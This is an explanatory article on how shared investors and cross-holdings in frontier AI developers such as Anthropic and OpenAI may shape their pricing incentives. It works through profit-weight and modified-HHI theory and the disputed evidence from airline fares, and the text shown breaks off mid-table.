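# Investor influence on pricing, compute sharing and safety spending among AI developers

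## Who owns and finances the frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers train models that are at or near the highest capability yet reached. Five American companies stand out: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, which makes Gemini; Meta, which makes the Muse models; and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI and its Grok models. They compete for customers, researchers and chips. Outside investors have financed much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth, and many of these funds, cloud companies and chip makers own stakes in more than one developer.

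Economists and competition lawyers have asked for years, about other industries, whether an owner of two rivals would want them to compete less hard and whether it could make that happen. For AI developers, the relevant decisions are what they charge, who gets computing power, and how much they spend on testing and securing their models. Whether an investor would gain from steering those decisions, whether it has the means to, and whether it has done so are separate questions. Ownership figures mostly help answer the first. A fund can profit when two of its companies stop undercutting each other, even if it has no vote in either.

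A shared investor is any investor with stakes in two or more frontier developers. Economists call this common ownership when the investor is an outsider, such as a pension manager, and a cross-holding when one competitor holds shares in another, as Google does in Anthropic.

### Shares, notes, rounds and offerings

A share is a unit of ownership that entitles its holder to part of a company's profit and value and, usually, to a vote. In a funding round, a private company sells new shares to investors it has chosen, at a price that implies a value for the whole company. A convertible note is a loan that its holder can exchange for shares on agreed terms. In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public and they begin to trade on a stock exchange. The company may also sell shares to selected buyers at the same time, in a private placement.

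Issuing new shares dilutes existing investors' stakes. An investor with 27 of a company's 100 shares owns 27% of it. If the company then issues 20 shares to someone else, the investor's stake falls to 22.5%.

The conversion price of a note can matter more than the sum lent. Amazon's notes in Anthropic convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83, so a $1,000 note converts into stock worth about $16,000 at the higher conversion price and almost $40,000 at the lower one. What Anthropic owes its noteholders also rises with its share price. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has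 pared gains since* (2026) attributes mainly to a non-cash charge on these notes.

Alphabet and Meta have been public companies for many years. SpaceX listed in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November. Anthropic's shares ended their first day on the Nasdaq at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The offering and a $26 billion private placement together raised more than $107 billion. OpenAI is still private but may list as early as 2027, and it is reportedly seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

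### Four kinds of financier

Venture and growth funds pool money from institutions and wealthy people, buy shares in private companies and aim to sell them later at a profit. Venture funds invest early, while growth funds invest larger sums in companies that already have revenue. Spark Capital, a traditional venture firm, led a funding round in Anthropic in 2023 and has a partner on its board. Other investors with large reported holdings in Anthropic are ICONIQ Capital, Coatue Management, Sequoia Capital and Menlo Ventures, according to press estimates listed in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

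Asset managers invest other people's savings, and sovereign funds invest a state's wealth. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic, by the same estimates. Many asset managers also run index funds, which buy shares in every company in a stock-market index in fixed proportions, without judging individual companies.

A strategic investor also supplies, buys from or competes with the company it invests in. Amazon and Google do all three with Anthropic. They rent it computing power, sell Claude to their own cloud customers and build rival models. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which draws on a copy of the confidential filing, reports that 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through the two companies. They kept roughly 16 cents of each dollar of those sales. Microsoft has a similar position at OpenAI.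 *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September, about 11% of Microsoft's total. A strategic investor can therefore earn from a developer's growth through both its shares and its own sales, but it can also lose customers to that developer.

Chip makers also invest in AI developers. The buyers in Anthropic's private placement were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to the news report *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). All of them sell chips, computing power or both.

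Lenders, finally, expect repayment with interest and usually hold no ownership stake. Amazon is partly a lender: besides its notes, it has agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Other lenders are exposed to a developer indirectly, through loans to its shareholders. The Japanese group SoftBank borrowed heavily while it was paying for its OpenAI shares, and one of its loans, for $10 billion, refers to the value of those shares. If they fall far enough, the lenders can demand collateral or early repayment, although SoftBank has not pledged the shares themselves, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026).

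### The largest stakes

Anthropic's listing produced the firmest ownership figures for any of the recent arrivals. In an amended filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 17 November, the company projected that Amazon would hold 14.7% of its stock after the offering and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* gives the share counts behind these percentages, 1.92 billion for Amazon and 1.79 billion for Google, as well as Nvidia's $10 billion contribution to the private placement.

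OpenAI has no public prospectus, so the best figures come from its investors' statements. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI, worth $135 billion, after OpenAI became a for-profit company in October 2025, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $81.3B revenue* (2026). Microsoft's percentage has since shrunk because OpenAI has raised a great deal of money from other investors.

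| Investor | Developer | Stake | As of | Kind of figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7%; 23.8% if it converted all its notes | 17 November 2026 | Filed, as a projection | Asianet Newsable |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.7% | 17 November 2026 | Filed, as a projection | Asianet Newsable |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | $10 billion in the private placement, or about 0.9% | November 2026 | Sum filed; percentage estimated from share counts | Clubic |
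| ICONIQ Capital | Anthropic | $17 billion, or between 1% and 2% | Before the IPO | Estimated | Asianet Newsable |
| Menlo Ventures | Anthropic | $14 billion, or between 1% and 2% | Before the IPO | Estimated | Asianet Newsable |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27%, since diluted | October 2025 | Company-stated | Associated Press |
| SoftBank | OpenAI | About 13%, for $64.6 billion paid in | October 2026 | Company-stated | Observer |

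Anthropic enlarged its offering after filing the projections, issuing 956 million new shares instead of the planned 801 million or so. But the private placement created fewer shares than planned, because its buyers paid $83 a share instead of the assumed $74 or so. Based on Clubic's share counts, and assuming Amazon converted as many notes as planned, Amazon held roughly 14.6% and Google roughly 13.5% on the day of listing, close to the projected stakes.

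The choice of share count makes a larger difference. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, and about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which adds shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those due to employees. Amazon's 14.7% stake is closer to 11% on a fully diluted basis. This may be how it fits under the 12% cap on Amazon's ownership that Infobae describes, though press accounts of the filing do not specify what the 12% is a percentage of. Google's ownership is capped at 14.99%.

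Amazon chose not to waive its cap, so it still holds a large block of unconverted notes, whose value rises and falls with Anthropic's. In June, Amazon reported $92.5 billion of Anthropic preferred stock (shares with a prior claim on the company's assets) and $97.9 billion of notes. The brokerage INDmoney divides the total by $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation when it last raised private money, to get 19.7%. It warns that this is an implied economic exposure, not a measure of common shares. Exposure is still the better measure of Amazon's incentives because it tracks what Amazon stands to gain. Neither exposure nor a count of common shares helps much in judging investors' power, because the stock that Amazon and Google hold has no votes.

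Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic are enormous in dollar terms but moderate relative to the size of their owners. At the expected IPO price, Google's stake was worth about 4% of Alphabet's market value. Amazon's was worth about 5% of its own market value, or up to 10% if all its notes were converted. Alphabet's shareholders still mostly own Google's own business, including the part that competes with Anthropic.

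A strategic investor can also buy on different terms from other investors. Amazon invested a further $5 billion in Anthropic in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Other investors had bought in at a valuation of $380 billion in February, and by April some were offering to invest at more than $800 billion.

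### How many investors the developers share

About 90 venture firms and other money managers had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic by June 2026, according to WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* (2026), which drew on PitchBook, a database of private investments. They made up about 42% of OpenAI's investors and roughly a third of Anthropic's. In September, a New York Times article that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026) also used PitchBook and counted at least 95 shared investors. It gives totals of roughly 230 investors for OpenAI and 300 for Anthropic, so the proportions had hardly changed over the summer. These totals imply that about 340 investors had backed only one of the two companies.

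Investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic include the funds Sequoia, Founders Fund, Coatue and Altimeter Capital, and the companies Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. The New York Times article also lists Google, but this is doubtful because other accounts of Google's holdings mention Anthropic and no stake in OpenAI. In early 2025 Google's parent, Alphabet, booked a gain of $8 billion on shares in SpaceX, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. SpaceX has since absorbed xAI, so unless Alphabet has sold all its SpaceX shares, it also has an indirect stake in that rival AI developer.

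Two outside investors, MGX and T. Rowe Price, each have stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and at least one more developer. MGX is a technology investor backed by the Abu Dhabi government, and T. Rowe Price is an American asset manager.

Counting investors by name gives each the same weight, although their stakes differ by orders of magnitude. Altimeter, Dragoneer and Greenoaks each reportedly put $2 billion into Anthropic's May 2026 round. At a valuation of $965 billion, that is about 0.2% of the company, and Amazon's stake is about seventy times as large. PitchBook's list also includes people who bought indirectly, from employees or early backers. Anthropic's prospectus is of limited help in identifying the larger investors, because it leaves out holders of less than 5% unless they are selling. It lists only Amazon and Alphabet as significant shareholders.

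A tally of venture deals also leaves out shares bought by index funds, which must buy a listed developer once it enters their index. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 15 trading days after listing. The analytics firm Intropic expects such funds to take up to 30% of the shares in the offering by the end of the year, which would be about 2% of the whole company. Funds that track the broad American market already own Alphabet and Meta, so common ownership of the listed developers will grow without any investor deciding to increase it.

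### Why investors stopped backing only one rival

Venture firms used to pick one company in each new field, take a large stake, put a partner on the board and give advice. Investing in a direct competitor counted as a conflict of interest because the partner would have heard one company's plans while owning part of the other. When Facebook went public in 2012, Accel Partners held 11.4% of it and had a partner on the board. Benchmark held 11% of Uber and a board seat when Uber went public.

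The amounts that AI developers now raise explain much of the change. Facebook raised $2.4 billion before it listed and Uber about $20 billion. By September 2026 Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion and OpenAI more than $180 billion. Few venture firms could invest on that scale, and some created special vehicles to raise more. In 2024 Menlo gathered $750 million from many smaller investors for Anthropic, and Thrive Capital did something similar for OpenAI. Even so, Menlo, Lightspeed and ICONIQ ended up with stakes that start at about 1%, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026), which summarises the New York Times piece. An investor with 1% has little claim to a board seat, and without one it has less inside information to misuse, which somewhat weakens the old objection.

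Fear of missing out also led funds to invest in rival developers. More than 20 firms turned Anthropic down in its early days, according to one of its investors, and many funds later wanted another chance to invest. Karan Mehandru of Madrona Venture Group told the New York Times that few large funds want to admit to having missed both companies. One venture capitalist asked WIRED, "Why wouldn’t you want to be in both Pepsi and Coke?" Mascarenhas, in *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, likens the practice to buying an index fund. This matters for competition because, like the owner of an index fund, an investor with stakes across the whole field cares more about how much the field earns than about which company earns it.

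The developers accepted investors who also backed their rivals. Sound Ventures, the firm of the talent manager Guy Oseary, had already invested in OpenAI when it wanted to invest in Anthropic around 2023. It asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, and both agreed, according to a person familiar with the matter. They waived the old custom against backing competitors, which had protected companies from investors with divided loyalties. By then, the developers' need for capital was outgrowing what venture firms could supply.

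SoftBank is a notable exception to the practice of investing in rival developers. Its chairman, Masayoshi Son, told an audience in Tokyo in November 2026 that he had passed up a chance to invest in Anthropic because SoftBank had already begun investing in OpenAI, Observer reports. SoftBank owns 13% of OpenAI, close to the share Accel once held in Facebook, and Son followed the older rule that an investor with a stake of that size does not back a competitor.

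## How a stake in a rival changes the incentive to compete

When a company considers a price cut, it counts the sales it would gain and ignores what competitors would lose as customers switch. Someone who owns part of both companies also bears part of that loss, so a price cut that raises the company's profit may leave the owner worse off. How much the rival's loss affects the pricing decision depends on who owns and who controls each company.

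### Where the theory came from

Rotemberg (1984), in *Financial transaction costs and industrial performance*, began with savers who spread their money over many companies, which cheaper trading and mutual funds make easier. A manager who acts for these shareholders has less reason to take business from another company they own. This can happen without any instruction from the shareholders, as long as the manager knows what they own and cares about it.

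Competitors that own shares in each other raise a similar problem. In Reynolds and Snapp's (1986) model in *The competitive effects of partial equity interests and joint ventures*, each firm decides how much to produce, and every extra unit lowers the market price and the rival's profit. A firm that receives part of that profit therefore produces less. Even a small stake that brings no control has some effect, provided new competitors cannot easily enter the market.

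*Quantifying the competitive effects of production joint ventures* (Bresnahan and Salop, 1986) examines factories that competitors own together. The partners can divide control over decisions differently from profits, so the paper adapts the standard measure of market concentration to account for both.

In *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, Salop and O'Brien (2000) built a general framework that separates financial interest, which is a claim on profit, from corporate control. They modelled it on the analysis of mergers between competitors. The parallel is imperfect because a merger gives the buyer all of the profit and control, whereas a partial owner can have much of one and none of the other.

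### The profit weight

Take a firm, j, and its rival, k. Each investor i has cash-flow rights in firm j, written β_ij, and control rights, written γ_ij. Suppose that firm j's managers try to maximise what their investors earn from both firms together, and that they give each investor's earnings a weight equal to that investor's control rights. This comes to the same thing as maximising firm j's own profit plus λ times firm k's profit, where

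λ = Σ(γ_ij β_ik) / Σ(γ_ij β_ij), summed over all investors i.

The number λ is the profit weight. The upper sum is large when the people who control firm j also own much of firm k, and the lower sum is large when they own much of firm j itself. With λ = 0, firm j's managers behave as ordinary competitors. With λ = 1, they value a dollar of firm k's profit as much as a dollar of firm j's, as they would if the two firms had merged. With λ = 0.1, they would give up a dollar of firm j's profit if it brought firm k more than ten dollars.

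An investor adds to the sum in the numerator only if it has both some control over firm j and a financial interest in firm k. Firm j can put a large weight on firm k even if firm k puts none on firm j.

### A worked pricing example

Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells a quantity equal to 1 − its own price + 0.5 × the rival's price. If one of them raises its price by 0.01, it loses 0.01 units of sales and the rival gains 0.005.

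With λ = 0, both firms charge 0.667. At that price, a firm that raises its price slightly gains about as much from the customers who stay as it loses from those who leave, so it has no reason to do so. But its rival would gain 0.005 units of sales at 0.667 each, or about 0.0033. A firm with λ = 0 ignores this gain, while a firm with a positive λ counts part of it, which makes a slightly higher price worthwhile. When both firms have the same λ, each charges 2 / (3 − λ).

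One investor holds 10% of each firm, and each firm's founder holds 50% of that firm and none of the other. Thousands of people own the remaining 40%, each with a stake too small to affect the sums. Every share carries one vote, so control rights equal cash-flow rights. The upper sum is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The lower sum adds the investor's 0.01 to the founder's 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for a total of 0.26. This gives λ = 0.01 / 0.26 = 0.038 and a price of 0.675, an increase of 1.3%.

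The smaller the founders' stakes, the larger the effect:

| Who owns the two firms | Profit weight | Price | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared investor | 0 | 0.667 | None |
| Investor with 10% of each, without votes; founders with 50% | 0 | 0.667 | None |
| Investor with 10% of each; founders with 50% | 0.038 | 0.675 | +1.3% |
| Investor with 10% of each; founders with 20% | 0.2 | 0.714 | +7.1% |
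| Investor with 10% of each; founders with 10% | 0.5 | 0.800 | +20% |
| Investor with 10% of each; all other owners tiny | Close to 1 | Close to 1.000 | Close to +50% |

The investor without votes would gain just as much from higher prices as the investor with votes, but it has no weight in the managers' decisions, so its control rights and λ are both zero. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so the two companies are closer to this case than to the others, unless their other rights give them influence.

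These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for AI. The demand figures are invented, real developers have very large computing costs, and customers choose between more than two developers.

### Why critics reject the full-merger result

The last row of the table is hard to believe. The two firms price as if they had merged, even though the investor owns 10% of each and people with no stake in the rival own the other 90%.

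This happens because the formula multiplies control by ownership. A person with 0.001% of the shares has 0.001% of the control, and the product is so small that even tens of thousands of such products add up to very little. Nine-tenths of the owners therefore have almost no effect on the result. Even a small stake is enough for the investor. If it holds 1% of each firm, and a separate group of 99,000 small savers owns the rest of each, with 0.001% apiece, λ is 0.91 and the price rises by more than 40%.

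Critics object that small shareholders have some influence as a group. They all want their own company to win customers, and they can vote for directors who agree with them or sell to a bidder who would run the company more aggressively. Defenders of the formula reply that most small shareholders don't vote and struggle to organise, so an investor with 10% may well be the one that managers listen to most. This is a fair point about who has the most influence, but it doesn't show that managers ignore everyone else.

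The result depends heavily on how managers combine their owners' wishes. Suppose they instead average the weight each owner wants them to put on the rival, in proportion to votes. The investor, who has equal stakes in both firms, wants a weight of 1, while all the other owners want 0. If the investor has 10% of the votes, the average is 0.1 and the price rises by 3.4%, whether the other owners are founders or small savers. Compared with the standard formula, this price rise is somewhat larger when the other owners are founders and much smaller when they are small savers.

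The problem also affects measurements of real companies. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021), in *Common Ownership in America*, calculated profit weights for large listed American firms over almost four decades and found that the weights vary a good deal with the share of a firm that individual savers hold. If a shared investor keeps a voting block when a developer sells stock to the public, the developer's calculated λ can therefore rise just because its other owners have become smaller. That increase would not prove that the investor has gained power.

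Control can also exceed ownership, and then the formula gives weights above 1. Suppose someone owns all of firm A and half of firm B, and makes every decision at both. Firm B's weight on firm A is 1 / 0.5 = 2. In the pricing example, firm A would charge 0.957 and firm B 1.217, compared with 1.0 for both after a full merger. The owner keeps all of firm A's earnings but only half of firm B's, and so profits from driving firm B's customers to firm A. Salop and O'Brien stress that a partial stake with full control can therefore harm competition more than a merger.

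### The modified Herfindahl index

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. Two firms with 50% each give 50² + 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The index treats firms as separate even when they share owners.

The modified index (MHHI) adds the links between them. For each firm j and each rival k, one multiplies the two market shares and the profit weight that j puts on k, then adds all these products to the ordinary index:

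MHHI = HHI + Σ(s_j s_k λ_jk), summed over all pairs of different firms in both directions, where s is market share.

In the founder example, each firm has half the market and λ is about 0.038. The addition is 2 × 50 × 50 × λ, or about 192 points using the unrounded λ, which brings the MHHI to 5,192. As λ approaches 1, the index approaches 10,000, the figure for a monopoly.

The index comes from a model in which firms sell an identical product and choose how much to produce. In that model, the average profit margin in the market equals the MHHI, on a scale from 0 to 1, divided by the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. In the pricing example above, firms sell different products and set prices, so the index gives only a rough idea of the outcome.

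Another difficulty is that the MHHI depends on market shares, which are affected by prices, quality and luck as well as by ownership. If a developer releases a much better model, its market share and its prices may both rise, and the MHHI will change even though no investor has bought or sold stock. Researchers who compared the index with air fares ran into this problem, and it would be at least as serious in AI, where market shares change with each generation of models.

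### When the investor is itself a competitor

The shared investor discussed so far is outside both firms and needs someone inside them to act on its behalf. Google doesn't, because it owns shares in Anthropic and also sells Gemini, which competes with Claude.

Suppose firm B owns 13.7% of firm A, which was Google's projected stake in Anthropic, the shares carry no votes, and nobody else owns parts of both firms. Firm A's managers have no reason to consider firm B's profit, so they give it zero weight. Firm B's managers count 13.7 cents of every dollar firm A earns, because that share belongs to their company. In the pricing example, firm B raises its price from 0.667 to 0.691 (3.7%). Because its rival is now less aggressive, firm A raises its price to 0.673 (0.9%). If the two firms start with equal market shares, the MHHI rises by about 340 points.

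Firm B has not asked firm A for anything, and no rule about votes or board seats at firm A would make a difference. An outside investor may have an incentive to soften competition but no means of doing so, whereas a competitor has both as soon as it buys the shares, because it sets its own prices. Google's stake in Anthropic is therefore most likely to affect what Google charges for Gemini. It could secondarily affect what Anthropic charges for Claude, which in theory would happen without pressure from Google, as an ordinary response to a rival's higher price.

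If founders hold 50% of each firm, an outside investor would need to own about 20% of both, with full voting rights, to create the same profit weight (λ = 0.137).

The profit weight does not depend on how large the stake is relative to its owner. Google's stake in Anthropic made up only about 4% of Alphabet's market value at the expected offering price. If Google loses a customer to Anthropic, it still gets back 13.7 cents of each dollar of profit that Anthropic makes on that customer, whatever the size of Google's search business.

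Where the lost customers go matters more. In the example, half of the sales that firm B loses by raising its price go to firm A. If only a tenth did, because most customers switched to a third company or stopped buying, firm B's price would rise by 0.7% instead of 3.7%. Google's incentive to compete less aggressively with Anthropic is therefore weak wherever most of Google's customers would switch to OpenAI.

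The incentive also may not affect everyone who makes decisions in a large company. The people who set Gemini's prices may have sales targets for Gemini and get no reward when Anthropic's shares rise. The theory applies best to decisions that Google's top executives make themselves, because they are responsible for the value of the whole company.

In all these cases, each firm sets its price alone. Economists have also asked whether cross-holdings help rivals keep prices high together over a long period without an explicit agreement. A firm with a stake in its rival gains less by undercutting it. But it also loses less in a price war, because it shares in the rival's remaining profit and a rival with a stake of its own competes less aggressively. The threat of a price war deters both firms from undercutting each other, so in models where firms choose quantities, weakening that threat can make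 collusion harder to sustain. In a well-known model where firms set prices, an additional stake never makes collusion harder and may make it easier.

### Founders, fund managers and their incentives

The link between ownership and control has less evidence behind it than any other part of the theory. O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, lists it first among the open issues and describes the early empirical work as "not well tethered to economic theory". Much of that work relies on a framework from 2000 that O'Brien himself co-wrote.

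The clearest problem with this reasoning arises when a founder controls most of the votes. The worked example gives the investor with 10% influence in proportion to its shares, although a founder with 50% can block any resolution and needs only one more vote to pass one. If the founder decides alone and owns nothing in the rival, λ is zero and the shared investor has no effect on the price. Some economists reply that even a founder with firm control pays attention to other shareholders, because their support makes it easier to raise money and keep directors. Developers that have to raise billions every few months have particular reason to do so, although investors' influence then comes from the prospect of further funding and depends little on their votes.

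Executives and staff who hold stock in their own company and none in its rival lower the profit weight, λ, because they have both control and a strong interest in that one company. If the data cover only the large outside investors, the model will leave out some of the people with the most say and make λ too high.

When a fund owns the shares, the asset manager votes them, but the profits belong to its clients. If the manager charges 0.1% a year and higher product prices raise the value of its holdings by $1 billion, its fees rise by about $1 million a year and the clients keep the rest. The manager would have to pay for any campaign to influence the companies and bear the legal risk. On those figures, an index fund manager seems to have little reason to attempt one.

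By contrast, venture fund managers commonly keep about a fifth of their investors' gains, so the same $1 billion might bring them $200 million. The objection about weak incentives, which economists developed for index funds, therefore applies much less to venture funds. However, a venture fund with 1% of a developer still has little control, so it may have less power to act on its stronger motive.

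Defenders of the theory also reply that investors may soften competition by doing nothing. A shareholder with a large stake in a single company would press its managers to cut prices and take customers from competitors, but a shareholder with equal stakes in all the competitors has no reason to. Doing nothing requires no effort and leaves no record, so this explanation is plausible but very hard to test. It also assumes that managers would compete less hard without the pressure, which is doubtful for developers whose founders badly want to win.

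### Investors who own the customers too

A widely diversified investor owns stakes in AI developers and also in the banks, retailers and software companies that buy AI, whose profits fall when AI prices rise. O'Brien counts this among the main gaps in the debate, since the theory usually covers one industry while the largest investors hold stakes in many.

In the pricing example, an investor that owns shares in both firms and none in their customers would prefer a price of 1.0. If it also had a claim on the customers' gains from the products, half as large as its claim on the sellers' profits, its preferred price would fall to 0.667, the same price the firms would charge if they competed without a shared owner. If the two claims were equal, it would prefer the products to sell at cost.

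So an index fund that tracks the whole stock market might reasonably want cheap AI. This argument is weaker when the buyers are households and private companies, which are not in the fund's portfolio. Business customers may also pass some of the benefit of a lower price on to their own customers, and the fund doesn't receive that part. A fund that has put most of its money into developers and chip makers has little invested in AI's customers to offset what it would lose from lower prices. A count of shared investors that combines index funds with specialist AI funds therefore can't show whether those investors, taken together, would gain from higher or lower prices.

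### Products that are not substitutes

All the price increases above occur because the two firms sell substitutes, so one gains when the other raises its price. Many of the links between AI companies are instead between sellers of complements, where a higher price for one product reduces sales of the other. For example, a developer needs chips and data centres, so when demand for its models rises, demand for chips and data centres rises too.

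Shared ownership then has the opposite effect. If demand in the example is instead 1 − own price − 0.5 × the other firm's price, each firm charges 0.4 when it ignores the other's profit and 0.333 when it counts that profit as fully as its own. Customers pay less and both firms earn more in the second case. An investor in both Nvidia and OpenAI may therefore want cheaper chips or cheaper models, at least for sales between those two companies.

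Strategic investors are often both rivals and suppliers of the companies they invest in, which makes it harder to tell whether a stake strengthens or weakens their incentive to compete. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic in models and supplies it with computing power. If Anthropic wins a customer from Gemini, Google loses that sale, gains 13.7 cents per dollar of Anthropic's profit and may also earn money from the extra computing. The profit weight includes only Google's share of Anthropic's profit. A full account would add Google's margin on the computing, which could easily be worth more than that share.

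Profit is an awkward measure for companies at this stage. A developer may sell at a loss, with its shareholders' approval, to win customers it hopes to keep for years. "Profit" in the formula therefore has to mean the company's long-run value, which a low price today can increase. A shared investor might still object to the low price if it mainly moves customers from one of its companies to another, but might support it if it brings in people who had not used AI before.

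The weights can also apply to other decisions, including spending on safety, with some changes to the model. *Characteristics Design* (2026) applies them to product design, where each firm's choice of features affects what its rivals can earn from theirs. The general case is difficult to solve, so the paper concentrates on the case where every firm puts the same weight on every other firm. Holdings in AI are much more uneven. Google owns a large part of Anthropic and Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, but neither developer has a comparable stake in its investor. A single average weight would hide the most important differences.

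## What studies of shared ownership in other industries found

To find out whether shared ownership affects managers' decisions, which shareholder registers don't show, economists have compared prices, pay and research projects at companies with and without shared investors. They have studied American airlines the most, but still disagree about the results. Fewer studies cover venture capital, but the investors and companies they examine are more like those in AI.

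### Air fares

Each air route is a small market with its own competitors, and the US Department of Transportation publishes data on a sample of one ticket in ten. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, used this sample to test whether fares rise when the airlines on a route come to share more investors. They took the ownership data from the reports that investment managers with more than $100 million must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They measured common ownership by the part of the MHHI that shared investors add to the ordinary concentration index.

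A 2017 working-paper version, *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, compared each airline's fares on the same route across different quarters from 2001 to 2014, allowing for local incomes, population and the presence of low-cost carriers. It found that fares on the average route were 3–7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. For comparison, the industry's average net profit margin in 2015 was 4%.

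Past common ownership predicted airline fares and future common ownership did not, which suggests that investors weren't simply buying shares because they expected fares to go up. Passenger numbers also fell as common ownership rose, whereas growing demand would have raised both fares and passenger numbers.

The best evidence in the study comes from BlackRock's $13.5 billion bid in June 2009 for Barclays Global Investors (BGI), an asset manager whose parent bank needed capital after the financial crisis. Airlines made up a small part of the two firms' portfolios, so expected fares on particular routes are unlikely to have influenced the deal. But the deal changed the ownership of some airlines much more than others. BGI was AirTran's fifth-largest shareholder and BlackRock its seventeenth, and a combined firm would have been its second-largest. BlackRock had no large stake in American Airlines,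 so the deal made no difference there.

Azar and colleagues calculated how much the combined portfolio would add to common ownership on each route, then compared fares on the most affected third of routes with fares on the least affected third. The gap showed no trend before the announcement. Afterwards, fares on the most affected routes rose relative to those on the least affected. The estimates imply that the deal raised the average fare by about 0.5%, and that common ownership as a whole raised fares by 10–12%.

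The smaller figure deserves more trust. The deal added 91 points to the index on the average route, while common ownership as a whole added more than 2,000 points by 2014. The larger figure is therefore right only if the effect of a small change holds for one more than twenty times as big. In the years after the deal, United also merged with Continental, Southwest merged with AirTran, and American went bankrupt. The year-by-year estimates are adjusted for these events but are still uneven, with a statistically clear effect in 2012 and 2014 and none in 2010, 2011 or 2013.

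### The trouble with market shares

The MHHI is hard to interpret in studies of fares because it depends on market shares, which fares themselves affect. Suppose two airlines split a route equally and each gives the other's profits a weight of 0.5. Common ownership then adds 2 × 50 × 50 × 0.5 = 2,500 points to the index. If one airline cuts its fares and takes 80% of the passengers, the addition drops to 2 × 80 × 20 × 0.5 = 1,600, with no change in ownership. Fares and measured common ownership fall together, as the theory predicts, but here the fare cut caused the drop in the measure.

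The bias can also lead a researcher to underestimate any real effect of ownership. If an airline grows from 20% of the route to 50% by cutting fares, the addition rises from 1,600 to 2,500 while fares fall.

Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, argue that market shares explain the whole correlation between the common ownership index and fares. They recalculated the index twice, once with placebo (stand-in) values for ownership and once with placebo values for market shares. Their summary, *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* (2022), reports that the index still had a large correlation with fares when ownership was replaced, but none when market shares were replaced.

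Dennis and colleagues also questioned how much control the investors had. At least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters studied, and the original calculation assumed that a bankrupt airline's shareholders kept full control. When Dennis and colleagues removed either those shareholders' control or their claim on profit, the correlation became much weaker. It also lost statistical significance when they assumed that investors influence managers by threatening to sell their shares instead of by voting.

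In their reply, *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects”* (2022), Azar, Schmalz and Tecu identified a flaw in the placebo market shares. When two airlines each had half of a route and one left, the placebo gave the departed airline a share of zero but kept the other at 50%, so the shares no longer added up to 100%. The placebo index therefore moved whenever an airline entered or left, even if ownership stayed the same. The reply's corrected index, which follows only pairs of airlines present in consecutive quarters, had almost no correlation with market shares and a clear positive correlation with fares.

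The reply is convincing about this flaw, but it doesn't address the other half of the test, in which placebo ownership was still correlated with higher fares. Market shares therefore probably do create some of the original correlation. Azar and colleagues also accept that investors may choose airlines for reasons related to fares, so they do not call the route-by-route results causal. The causal argument therefore depends mostly on the BlackRock deal.

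Tecu (2021), in *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years*, points out that the effect of common ownership is stronger when bankruptcy periods are left out and disappears among bankrupt airlines. This is what one would expect if shareholders lose control in bankruptcy.

The choice of ownership data may matter even more. Lewis and Chugh, two economists at the US Justice Department writing in their own names, reproduced the original result almost exactly in *Common Ownership and Airlines* (2019). They then replaced the ownership records with another product from the same data company, which they prepared in four ways, and the effect fell to about zero in three of them. The table shows the fare increase that each main estimate implies for 2,000 points of common ownership.

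| Estimate | Implied change in fares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Each airline on a route compared with itself over time | +3.9% | Azar and colleagues, working paper |
| Each route as a whole compared with itself over time | +6.7% | Azar and colleagues, working paper |
| BlackRock's purchase of BGI | +11.4% | Azar and colleagues, working paper |
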